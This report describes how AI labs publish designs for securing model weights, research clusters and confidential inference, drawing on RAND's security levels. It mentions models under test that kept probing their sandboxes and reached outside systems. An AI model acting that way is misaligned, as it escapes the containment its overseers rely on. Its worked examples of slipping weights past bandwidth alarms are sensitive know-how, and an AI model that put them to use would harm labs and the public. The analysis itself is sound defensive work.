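# How AI labs publish the designs that secure their own infrastructure

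## What AI labs protect and where they describe it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several of them have published documents about how they secure their own systems. They explain who may open the files that hold a model, how data leaves a research cluster, and what went wrong when a model under test got onto the internet. In this report, a published design is any such document, including architecture posts, technical papers, security standards within safety policies and accounts written after incidents. Each one describes security controls, which are specific safeguards such as a required second approval or a block on outbound traffic.

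### Model weights

Most of these documents center on a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Training a frontier model takes data, engineering skill and a great deal of computing. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American policy research organization RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). To use stolen weights, a thief needs only computers and the model's architecture (the structure of the network before training), which the weights may reveal.

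Someone who steals a model's weights has a perfect copy that the developer cannot alter or withdraw. The monitoring, usage limits and account bans that a lab applies to its customers run on the lab's own servers, so they don't work on the stolen copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

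Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which makes their theft somewhat easier to spot and slow down. This is the reasoning behind egress control, which limits what data can leave a network, where it can go and how fast.

### What else a lab guards

Egress control protects unreleased algorithms much less than it protects weights. A researcher can memorize a better training method, and far more employees need to know such methods than need to read the weights. Partly for this reason, RAND left architecture, source code and training data out of its study, though it called their secrecy crucial to a lab's overall security. Training data is also hard to keep secret because labs scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers.

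Labs also hold versions of their models that they don't release to customers. Theo Bearman's *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) lists models without safeguards, which staff use in safety evaluations; models that researchers have trained to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior; and models tuned for higher capability in fields such as cybersecurity. A thief who took one of these would get more than the public product offers. Bearman also warned that some may never be fully evaluated because the company doesn't plan to release them.

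Some recent deployments have required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content for safety monitoring, which gives the provider more user data to protect. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* describes a system in which automated checks look for patterns of misuse across related conversations, while OpenAI staff have no access to the retained content.

The newest item on the list is the test environment. Labs let models run code inside a sandbox, an isolated space with restricted access to other systems, and a weak sandbox puts outside systems at risk as well as the lab's own. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that earlier models stopped when they hit a sandbox restriction, but a new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. Security staff, who had mostly worried about intruders, now also had to keep models from getting out.

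### Threat models and RAND's five levels

A threat model is a statement of which attackers a design should stop, what they want and what the design leaves out of scope. A list of controls is hard to judge without one. For example, requiring two employees to approve each access helps a lot against one bribed engineer but very little against an intruder who already controls both approvers' laptops.

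RAND's 2024 report gave the field a common vocabulary for this. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and built the scheme in four steps:

1. They sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it.
2. They compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. These run from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers, armed break-in and military takeover.
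3. Experts scored each vector for each class from 1 to 5. The score stands for the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic security.
4. The researchers defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. A control enters the scheme at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack that the control addresses, with adjustments from further rounds of expert comment.

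| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A hobbyist who points a downloaded scanning tool at thousands of addresses |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | A freelance hacker who tries stolen passwords at many firms and moves on |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A disgruntled engineer with access to the research cluster |
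| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | An intelligence agency for which the lab is one target among a hundred that year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A leading cyber power that makes one lab's model a national priority |

At SL3, RAND asks for two independent layers of security and for multi-party approval, which means no one person can open a sensitive resource alone. SL4 calls for four layers and for hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store. SL5 calls for eight layers and, outside production use, for keeping the weights on a network with no outside connection. Eight of the 38 attack vectors scored 1 for the three weaker attacker classes and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a lab that defends well against criminals may have no defense against those eight.

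Experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND called its benchmarks neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and in 2024 it judged SL5 "currently not possible." *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first attempt to write that level as a standard. It keeps RAND's cautious wording, describing a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority state operations.

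RAND's threat model is also narrower than the name "security level" suggests. It covers theft, copying or imitation of weights. It excludes poisoned training data, most prompt injection (hidden instructions in the text a model reads) and misuse through ordinary customer access. It also excludes many of the 2026 incidents in which models under test reached systems outside their sandbox, so a lab could meet SL4 and still have such incidents.

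### Where outsiders place the leading labs

The most recent assessment with a clear author and date is Bearman's, published on May 21, 2026 in The Attack Surface, a newsletter from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He judged the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which protects against criminal groups and insiders but not states. He saw some movement toward SL4. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it lets only approved programs run and limits outbound bandwidth. However, it enforced the bandwidth limit in the network, and SL4 requires hardware enforcement. Bearman found less public detail about OpenAI.

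Bearman gave no lab-by-lab measurement behind the SL3 figure, and The Attack Surface publishes individual views, not the institute's. The lapses he lists make SL3 look generous. In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The month before, a misconfigured content system had revealed the model's existence early, and the company had accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. None of these incidents was a theft of weights, but RAND's benchmark includes vendor security reviews and training on configuration errors at SL2, one level below SL3.

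The forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* gives another outside estimate, which is lower and rates companies individually. Its author guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and found Google DeepMind's claim to have implemented SL2 credible. xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated non-state thief, which the author thought very implausible. The two estimates differ by about a level, and both rest mainly on what the companies chose to disclose, so the published designs are a large part of the evidence for how secure the labs are.

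### Four kinds of published design

**Architecture posts** are the oldest kind. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 25, 2023) centered on "two-party control," the company's term for multi-party approval. Under this rule, nobody has standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It paired the rule with two existing standards for secure software development, which together let an outsider trace a deployed model back to the company that made it. Anthropic recommended that governments write these practices into procurement rules and said it was still implementing them itself.

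OpenAI then published two posts a month apart. *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for six measures, including trusted computing for AI chips and the use of AI in cyber defense. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* summarized them. The second post, *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), describes the research supercomputers the company runs, in what OpenAI called "high-level details." Architecture posts generally stay at that level, giving the components and the reasons for them but leaving out configurations, exceptions and test results.

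**Technical papers** cover narrower subjects in more depth. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, now Irregular, published a paper on confidential inference, a way of running a model that decrypts weights and user data only inside a hardware-protected area of a machine. Such papers specify which components must trust which others, so engineers can look for flaws in the design. They do not necessarily describe anything the company has deployed.

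**Security standards in safety policies** tie protection to what a model can do. An early example is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, which set capability thresholds and required stricter security at each one. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed that December. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers twelve developers' policies and lists the security of model weights among their shared components. The policies are clear about when more security becomes necessary but much less clear about what it will consist of. Bearman complained of a general lack of specificity about measures for higher-risk models, and Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, noted that the labs' frameworks differ in their thresholds, controls and the outside standards they draw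 on. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, the third tier in its policy, is more concrete than most. It lists egress bandwidth controls, two-party authorization, change management and control over the software on employees' machines. Anthropic also reserved the right to turn the measures off if it later found that a model had not crossed the threshold.

**Accounts after an incident** are published under pressure, and they can be the most specific of all. OpenAI's 2026 account, for example, covers cyber evaluations that outside parties ran on its models. In one, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access to imitate the conditions of a real attacker. In another, Irregular meant to keep the test offline, but a misconfiguration let the models onto the public internet. (Few people have expertise in this field. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav,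 also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, according to the firm's web page *Securing AI Model Weights*.) Such an account gives the test conditions, the failure and the steps the company took to contain it. It covers only the part of the system that broke, and the company writing it has a reputation to protect.

OpenAI's post of August 18, 2026 both explained an incident and sketched a new architecture. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company announced tighter sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing.

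### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Developer | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Anthropic | Two-party control, secure development |
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Security by capability threshold |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, first version |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Six measures for future infrastructure |
| June 2024 | OpenAI | Architecture of research supercomputers |
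| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 controls, including egress limits |
| June 2025 | Anthropic and Pattern Labs | Confidential inference |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Risk Report, with some security controls |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | A model that tested its sandbox |
| August 2026 | OpenAI, as reported by eWeek | Tighter isolation of research systems |
| 2026 | OpenAI | Incidents in outside cyber evaluations |

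RAND accepted that a lab's security team knows things it cannot responsibly share. It also warned that one team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond the company, and that policymakers need some way to engage with that view. This leads to three questions about these documents: how much they reveal to an attacker, what they have contributed to standards that other labs can use, and how security practitioners equipped to judge them have received them.

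## Research clusters and access to model weights

Labs train and test their models on research clusters, large groups of servers that run many experiments at once. They keep the weights of unreleased models in storage attached to these servers. Researchers have to load the weights, change code daily and run unfamiliar software alongside them, which makes the weights harder to defend than if they were isolated. A cluster's designers therefore have to decide who can open the weights, for how long, and how much data can leave the cluster afterwards.

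### OpenAI's design of June 2024

OpenAI built the clusters it described in 2024 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran jobs there with Kubernetes, software that starts and manages programs across many machines. In its threat model, OpenAI gave top priority to protecting unreleased weights, which the company called "core intellectual property," followed by algorithmic secrets and other sensitive assets. It named no attackers, so readers have to guess from the controls whether it expected to stop a bribed employee, a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

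For login, OpenAI used Azure Entra ID, Microsoft's account service, which can demand extra proof when a new session looks risky and can flag unusual logins. This helps against a thief who signs in with a stolen password from an unfamiliar machine. It helps much less against an intruder who already controls an employee's laptop and works inside the employee's open session. OpenAI did not say what its staff use as a second proof of identity, although some kinds are much easier to steal than others. According to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, an article from the industry group behind a common login standard, OpenAI protects its own staff and infrastructure with YubiKeys, a brand of hardware security key. These keys check that a login page is genuine, which defeats most phishing. The company may have used them in 2024 without mentioning it.

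Once someone is on the cluster, Kubernetes role-based access control limits each user or program to the permissions of an assigned role. When a researcher submits a job, an admission controller checks it against a security baseline that limits its privileges and network access. For some higher-risk tasks, OpenAI added gVisor, which puts an extra barrier between a program and the host machine's operating system. Together these measures should stop a malicious software package in one experiment from taking over the machine and reaching other teams' work. OpenAI didn't define "higher-risk," so outsiders can't know how many jobs ran without gVisor.

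The network rules limit what a program can do if it turns malicious anyway. OpenAI blocked all outbound traffic by default and allowed connections only to destinations on an approved list. It kept the list short by using private links, which connect to other cloud services without crossing the public internet. Malware on the cluster then can't simply connect to its author's server. A thief could still look for a permitted destination that accepts uploads from anyone, such as a code-sharing site. OpenAI reasonably didn't publish the list, but it also didn't explain who may add to it or how it checks permitted sites for this weakness.

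Programs on the cluster need their own credentials, including passwords, access keys and service accounts (accounts that belong to software). OpenAI kept these in key management services, where only authorized users and workloads could fetch or change them. An attacker who breaks into one experiment therefore shouldn't find a file containing the keys to all the others. An attacker who controls an authorized job can still read that job's key. How much damage this does depends on how long the key stays valid, which OpenAI didn't state.

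OpenAI built its own tool, AccessManager, to control access to its resources. Each resource has a policy, strict or loose, that names the people who approve requests. Access to storage that holds model weights requires multi-party approval, and permission for sensitive resources expires unless renewed. These rules address the risks of an employee acting alone, a single hijacked account, and old permissions that staff accumulate as they change projects.

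OpenAI also connected GPT-4 to AccessManager to suggest roles. People who can't find the right narrow role tend to ask for a broad one, and a good search tool makes this less likely. The model could suggest the wrong role, so a person checks the choice at the request and, where the policy requires it, again at approval. The approval check depends on approvers reading the requests, because an approver who agrees to everything adds a delay and a log entry but little protection. OpenAI didn't publish the share of requests that approvers refuse, which would be one of the more informative numbers about such a system.

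Anyone who can change these rules can get around them, so the build pipeline, the automated system that tests and installs infrastructure changes, matters as much as the storage. OpenAI restricted who can create or start infrastructure pipelines, partly because the pipelines can read secrets, and required multi-party approval before new code goes live. It also kept the cluster's configuration as code, and automated checks enforced the expected version on every change, usually several times a day. A single engineer therefore can't quietly add a destination to the approved list, and an unauthorized manual edit should last hours at most, though that may be long enough to copy a file. OpenAI didn't explain how it vets the outside software that enters the pipeline.

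OpenAI also allowed exceptions to the rules, with other controls to compensate, and called them "vital" in some cases because research needs fast changes to infrastructure. Nearly every large organization has such exceptions, and OpenAI was candid in admitting them. But how closely the design is followed in practice depends on these exceptions, and OpenAI did not say how many there were or how long they typically lasted.

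The post's section on weights mostly applies these layers to the storage that holds them. OpenAI wrote that the protections "may include" multi-party approval to open the storage, private links that keep it off the public internet, and outbound rules that block any destination not on a list. That phrase is weaker than a commitment. OpenAI added detection tools in case those measures fail, and deliberately withheld the details. It also reported a penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break in) by a leading outside consultancy, but did not name the firm or give its findings.

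### One request for a checkpoint

The table shows how OpenAI's 2024 system would handle a researcher's request to study a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. It separates what the company stated from what a reader has to infer.

| Step | What OpenAI stated | What a reader has to infer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sign in | Entra ID checks new sessions for risk | The second proof of identity |
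| 2. Connect | A VPN, an encrypted connection, leads into the research environment | That the researcher must connect before making a request |
| 3. Find the resource | The researcher searches in AccessManager, and GPT-4 suggests a role | That a narrow role exists for this one checkpoint |
| 4. Ask | The researcher requests a role | That the researcher must give a reason |
| 5. Get approval | AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the policy, and weight storage requires multi-party approval | How many people approve, and whether the researcher counts as one of the parties |
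| 6. Receive access | The permission has an end date | Whether it lasts an hour or a month |
| 7. Load the checkpoint | Azure checks identity and permission at the storage, which the job reaches over a private link | That a job on the cluster reads the file, and not the researcher's laptop |
| 8. Leave a record | Auditability is a goal of the access system | That the system logs each read and someone reviews the log |
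| 9. Lose access | The permission lapses unless renewed | Whether a renewal needs fresh approval |

The chain is weakest between steps 7 and 9. Once a permission expires, the researcher can't open the original weights again, but copies made while it was valid are unaffected. OpenAI didn't state whether a job can write a second copy of the weights elsewhere on the cluster, or whether anything deletes such copies. After approval, much of the protection therefore depends on the outbound rules, which in 2024 controlled where data could go, though OpenAI mentioned no limit on how much data could be sent.

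### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

The most distinctive item in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is a limit on volume. The company published the report that May, when it released Claude Opus 4. It hadn't determined that the model needed ASL-3 protection but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the protection as a precaution. Its main concern about theft, which also differed from OpenAI's, was that a thief could run the model without safeguards and get sustained help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

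Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic specified which attackers its security standard covers: politically motivated hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, ordinary insiders and untargeted campaigns by state-sponsored groups. The standard excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, along with roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from undisclosed software flaws. This boundary is clear enough for outsiders to challenge, though critics have disputed whether Anthropic met the standard.

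Anthropic defines "basic" insider risk as the risk from employees who have no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights. Employees who have such access, or can request it for a limited time, count as "sophisticated" insiders, and ASL-3 excludes them. The researcher in the checkpoint example would therefore be out of scope from the day they joined the team, regardless of their skill. RAND's SL3, which outsiders often treat as equivalent to ASL-3, covers insiders without this exclusion. A company could meet ASL-3 as written and still fall short of SL3's protection against the staff closest to the weights.

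Some ASL-3 controls do apply to these employees. One is two-party control, which works much as Anthropic described it in 2023, with a stated reason, a second person's authorization and a time limit. Anyone who requests the weights must also authenticate with a hardware security key. The scheme closely resembles OpenAI's AccessManager, though OpenAI didn't mention a hardware key or a written reason. Anthropic didn't say whether the approver also needs a hardware key. If not, an intruder could attack the approver's account instead.

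Anthropic also set out six ways an attacker might get to the weights. Four concern the first break-in: employee devices, software suppliers, physical intrusion and cloud services. The other two are the later steps of gaining higher privileges and getting the data out. Anthropic lets only approved programs run on staff devices, to block malware. It protects against tampered code with extra reviews for some changes, cryptographic signatures on every change to sensitive code, and a designated team that owns each critical part. Claude helps review routine changes, so a model is part of the security process, as GPT-4 is in AccessManager.

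These are a few of more than 100 new controls, most of which Anthropic described only briefly because security professionals already know them. Anthropic also reported that 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or related roles, a figure few companies publish. Its own policy had anticipated 5 to 10 percent. The figure reflects spending and is weak evidence of how well the controls work. Anthropic listed reducing "exceptions and bypasses" among its remaining tasks, so it had the same problem that OpenAI acknowledged in 2024.

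OpenAI's 2024 post covered only research clusters, while Anthropic also requires cloud partners that run its models to apply controls equivalent to its own, including access approval and protections against insiders. For its OpenAI for Countries program, OpenAI later promised that no individual or entity would gain access without its direct approval, and it planned a review before new models go to the program's sites.

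### How a bandwidth limit protects a large file

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, the announcement that accompanied the report, identifies the bandwidth limit as the control more specific to model weights. A thief can send out a password or a customer list in a second, but weights run to terabytes, so the limit makes the transfer take a long time and gives the lab's security staff more chances to notice and stop it.

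The calculation needs only the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

time in seconds = 8 × file size in bytes ÷ speed in bits per second

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and outbound traffic is limited to 100 megabits per second, copying the weights out takes about 44 hours (16 trillion bits over 160,000 seconds). The size and the limit are assumptions, since Anthropic published neither. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes about 18.5 days, so a thief would have to avoid detection for more than two weeks instead of about two days.

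A thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights first. Labs commonly store each number in a model with 16 bits, and a thief can round the numbers to 8 or even 4 bits. The rounded model usually performs somewhat worse but remains useful. Assuming that the original uses 16 bits per number, the times become:

| Copy that the thief sends | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
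|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per number | 2 TB | 44 hours | 18.5 days |
| Rounded to 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 9.3 days |
| Rounded to 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 4.6 days |

A lab should therefore set its limit for the smallest copy worth stealing. To make the 4-bit copy take 30 days, the limit would have to be about 1.5 megabits per second. Limits this low can still carry a lot of text. At roughly four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens of plain text every second. Large legitimate transfers, such as backups or the delivery of a finished model to the servers that will run it, are harder to accommodate. Each needs an exception, and a thief who can hide inside an exception escapes the limit.

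The limit also has to cover the whole environment. If a lab caps each machine at 10 megabits per second, an intruder who controls 50 machines can send 500 megabits per second and copy out the full 2 terabytes in about nine hours. An intruder who takes over the network equipment may also be able to raise a limit enforced in software. Hardware enforcement, which RAND requires at SL4, would make this harder.

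A lab can publish the method with little risk, because anyone who knows that weights are large can work it out, but publishing the threshold would help a thief. If an alarm sounds at 5 megabits per second, again an assumed figure, a thief who knows this can send the 4-bit copy at 4.5 megabits per second and finish in about ten days without setting it off. A thief who doesn't know has to guess. Sending at 10 megabits per second triggers the alarm, while a cautious 1 megabit per second takes about 46 days, which gives other controls much more time to catch the intruder. Anthropic withheld its limits, so an outsider can check the logic of the control but can't calculate how long it would delay a theft.

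In May 2025, Anthropic's limits on outbound data may have given it little time to detect a theft of model weights. The company called the limits preliminary and experimental, and said only that it expected "over time" to make them low enough that undetected theft would be very difficult. Anthropic had already learned from the work which data leaves its systems, since it had to know this before it could restrict the flow. The company also presented the limits as preparation for air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case weights eventually need them.

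### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Other developers have published much less about who can open their weights. The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) assigns each dangerous capability a security level from RAND's scale. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals for each level but not the specific controls RAND listed, so it can choose its own measures, and outsiders have no checklist to test them against.

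Google DeepMind places models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons under "Security Level 2+," which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. It says this level may include measures such as background checks, a dedicated insider risk team and a 24-hour response team. It mentions measures against "unilateral access," meaning one person opening the weights alone, only in a footnote about Security Level 3, which it recommends for models that substantially accelerate AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic described multi-party approval as already in place.

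The framework doesn't show whether one employee at Google can open the weights of a cyber-capable model. Google DeepMind notes that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended levels, and Google has run a large security operation for decades. The framework also lets the company accept weaker security than it recommends if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. A low standard across the industry could therefore be used to justify a low standard at Google. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the stronger Level 2+ but criticized the continued reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

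xAI (2026) covers security in a few paragraphs of its framework of June 30. It mentions encryption of weights, role-based access and real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorized transfer. It promises a documented "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers its defenses should stop, including insiders and state-sponsored groups. The list is shorter than Anthropic's but covers more, since it doesn't exclude state-sponsored groups that target the company specifically. xAI explains far less about how it would stop these attackers. xAI doesn't mention a second approver, an expiry date for access or a limit on outbound data.

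xAI has dropped its earlier claim that it could stop a motivated non-state thief, which AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticized as unjustified. The 2026 text instead cites NIST 800-171, a U.S. government standard for contractors that handle sensitive information, and SOC 2 Type II, an audit of whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These references are easier to verify. However, neither standard was written with the theft of model weights in mind, and xAI no longer tells readers which thief its current defenses would defeat.

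Meta's published policy, the Frontier AI Framework, is also one of the twelve that METR compared. Access controls have a narrower role at Meta than elsewhere, because the company has released the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. They matter for models it hasn't yet released or has decided to keep private.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | xAI, 2026 |
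|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver for weights | Yes | Yes, plus a hardware key for the requester | Possible measure at Level 3 | Not mentioned |
| Access expires | Yes, length not given | Yes, length not given | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Control on outbound data | Approved destinations only | Limited bandwidth, threshold not given | Aim stated, no method | Monitoring |
| Attackers named | No | Yes, with exclusions | Broad groups | Broad groups |

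Only the two most specific documents describe systems already in use. The Google DeepMind and xAI documents are mainly policies that set out when protection should increase, so a gap in the table may reflect the type of document rather than the company's defenses.

### What OpenAI has added since 2024

OpenAI's 2024 post described an architecture on Azure alone, and readers have to piece together later changes from scattered sources. *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, an OpenAI job advertisement that was online in June 2026, shows that the company still used AccessManager. By then the team's work covered several cloud environments.

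The larger change is in who requests access. In 2024 the users in OpenAI's account were researchers and developers. The advertisement is for someone to extend AccessManager to AI agents, with permissions limited to particular actions and a set time. Each action should be traceable to the agent that took it, and agents should not share credentials. An agent can make hundreds of requests an hour, far more than human approvers can read, so OpenAI wants to automate routine access and plans to reserve closer control for sensitive resources.

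The advertised duties also include replacing "broad standing privilege" with access graded by risk. Standing privilege is permission that someone holds permanently, without having to request it. OpenAI had named time-limited, minimal access as a goal in 2024, but two years later it apparently still had enough standing privilege to make removing it a manager's task. It is unclear from the advertisement whether anyone had standing privilege over model weights, for which the 2024 rules already required approval and an expiry date. Because the advertisement describes work planned for a new hire, it is better evidence of what OpenAI lacked in mid-2026 than of what it has built since.

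OpenAI's 2024 design used gVisor only for some higher-risk tasks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stricter standards that require stronger sandboxes for all workloads running untrusted or model-generated code, SecurityWeek reported.

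## Confidential inference

Once a lab releases a model, it copies the weights from its research cluster to inference servers, which run the model for customers. Many of these servers are in cloud companies' data centers, and each must hold the weights in memory while customers use the model. Approval rules and bandwidth limits do little to stop an administrator who can read a server's memory directly. Confidential inference aims to prevent this with a form of hardware protection called a trusted execution environment (TEE).

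### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Companies routinely encrypt files on disks and traffic on networks. Protecting data during a computation is harder, because a processor normally needs the unencrypted numbers to multiply them. Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged it too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. The data therefore has to be decrypted during inference. On an ordinary rented server, the operating system can then read it, as can the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones) and any administrator or intruder who controls either.

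A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects a program's data from the hypervisor and administrators of the machine it runs on. The processor encrypts the memory of one program or virtual machine with a key held in protected registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still assigns memory and decides when the virtual machine runs, but it can read only encrypted data. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would otherwise let an administrator pause the program and inspect it. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026), the technology has become practical because newer systems from AMD and Intel can protect a whole virtual machine running ordinary software, whereas Intel's early version, SGX, required purpose-built programs.

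A user on the other side of the internet can't see whether a server has this protection or what program runs behind it. Attestation supplies that evidence in four steps:

1. At startup, the hardware computes a hash of the first piece of software. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing one character of the file gives a different fingerprint.
2. The machine hashes each further piece before running it and folds the result into a running record: new record = hash(old record, fingerprint of the next piece).
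3. The hardware signs the final record with a private key. A chain of certificates links that key to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The user's software, or another verifier, checks the signature and compares the record with the value it expects. It also sends a fresh random number that the signed report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.

Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software behaves well. If an engineer adds a line to the approved program that saves a copy of every prompt, the record changes and the verifier refuses to send data. But if the line was already there when the company approved the program, the check succeeds. To find such a line, someone has to read the source code and then confirm that the running program came from it. The best way to confirm this is a reproducible build, which means that anyone who compiles the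 published source gets exactly the same file. Without one, outsiders have a signed fingerprint of a program they can't inspect.

The record also covers only what the designers chose to include. If it omits a setting that a program reads at startup, the operator can change the program's behavior without changing its fingerprint. Gloria Z thought such gaps were perhaps the most likely way for these systems to fail, because an attacker who finds one doesn't have to break any cryptography.

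A key server can use attestation to control access to encrypted files. It holds the decryption key and releases it only to a machine whose attestation report matches the approved record. A tampered server can still start up and receive the files, but it can't decrypt them.

### One request through the 2025 design

A paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic gives a general reference design for confidential inference. It is written for three parties: the company that owns the model, the user who owns the data, and the cloud provider that owns the machine. Each should be able to treat the other two as potential thieves. An accompanying Anthropic post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), describes the version the company was exploring for itself.

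Anthropic split the inference server into two parts. Most of the software is in the untrusted part, where engineers can change it often without affecting confidentiality. The other part, a small program called the trusted loader, runs in a separate virtual machine and is the only one that handles decrypted data. It decrypts what it receives, passes it to the accelerator (the chip that does the model's arithmetic) and encrypts the results. Because the loader does so little, it is much easier to review than a full inference system.

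The lab encrypts the weights in advance and can then keep them in ordinary cloud storage. The rest of the sequence, with the key exchange taken from the paper's reference design, runs as follows:

1. The loader starts. A security chip on the machine, the trusted platform module, measures each stage of the startup.
2. The loader creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the key server a signed attestation report that contains the public key.
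3. The key server checks the report. If it matches the approved software, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key and sends it back. The untrusted software that carries the message can't open it.
4. The loader decrypts the weights and loads them onto the accelerator.
5. A customer's prompt arrives, encrypted, at Anthropic's API server. This machine decrypts it, converts it into tokens, handles most of the logic of the request and encrypts it again.
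6. The untrusted part of the inference server passes the encrypted request to the loader.
7. The loader decrypts the request and sends it to the accelerator, which runs the model.
8. The loader encrypts the answer, which returns to the customer through the API server.

| Place | User's prompt | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage | Not part of this design | Encrypted |
| API server | Readable | Never present |
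| Untrusted part of the inference server | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Trusted loader | Readable | Readable |
| Accelerator | Readable | Readable |

The weights are readable only in the last two places. The prompt is also readable on the API server, so customers would have to trust that server as well. Anthropic called its security equally important but did not cover it in the post. The paper describes a stricter alternative in which the customer's own software checks the attestation report and encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can decrypt it.

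Security depends heavily on who controls the key server, and the paper compares three places to put it. A cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the lab's administrator account there could edit the access policy to grant themselves the key without attacking the TEE. A key server on the lab's own hardware avoids this, but it is difficult to engineer and adds an outside connection that the lab must protect. The third option is to keep the key inside the TEE itself. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, but it is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

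For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline except when an inference server needs to decrypt the weights. Anthropic also raised the possibility that outside parties could check the trusted code and run independent key servers. Such a party could refuse to release a key, so it would have much more influence than an auditor who reports afterward.

### Chips without a confidential mode

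Some accelerators can form their own TEE, and the paper's example is NVIDIA's H100. Weights and prompts stay encrypted until they are inside the chip's private memory, and the chip produces its own attestation report. In the simpler of two arrangements, only the accelerator holds the keys, so the rest of the server forwards data it can't decrypt. In the other, a second TEE on the main processor decrypts the data and re-encrypts it for the accelerator.

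Other accelerators have no such mode. A designer can attach one to a TEE on the main processor, either with hardware rules that let only the TEE communicate with the accelerator or by treating the entire virtual machine as protected. The paper described this approach as "not airtight" because the data crosses from processor to accelerator unencrypted.

Anthropic designed its loader because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. The loader appears to the rest of the inference server as an accelerator that accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's secure build system, which signs only code that several engineers have reviewed. This extends the company's two-party control from people who access model weights to programs that run on them.

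In 2025, Anthropic's version supported attestation and had debugging disabled, but it lacked an important part of a full TEE because the features needed to share encrypted memory between a server and an accelerator weren't well established. Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers in the meantime to secure the hypervisor and the physical data center. In the paper's threat model, however, the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the hypervisor. Anthropic's version would therefore help against an intruder who had taken over the company's ordinary inference software, but much less against a cloud provider that was hostile or compromised.

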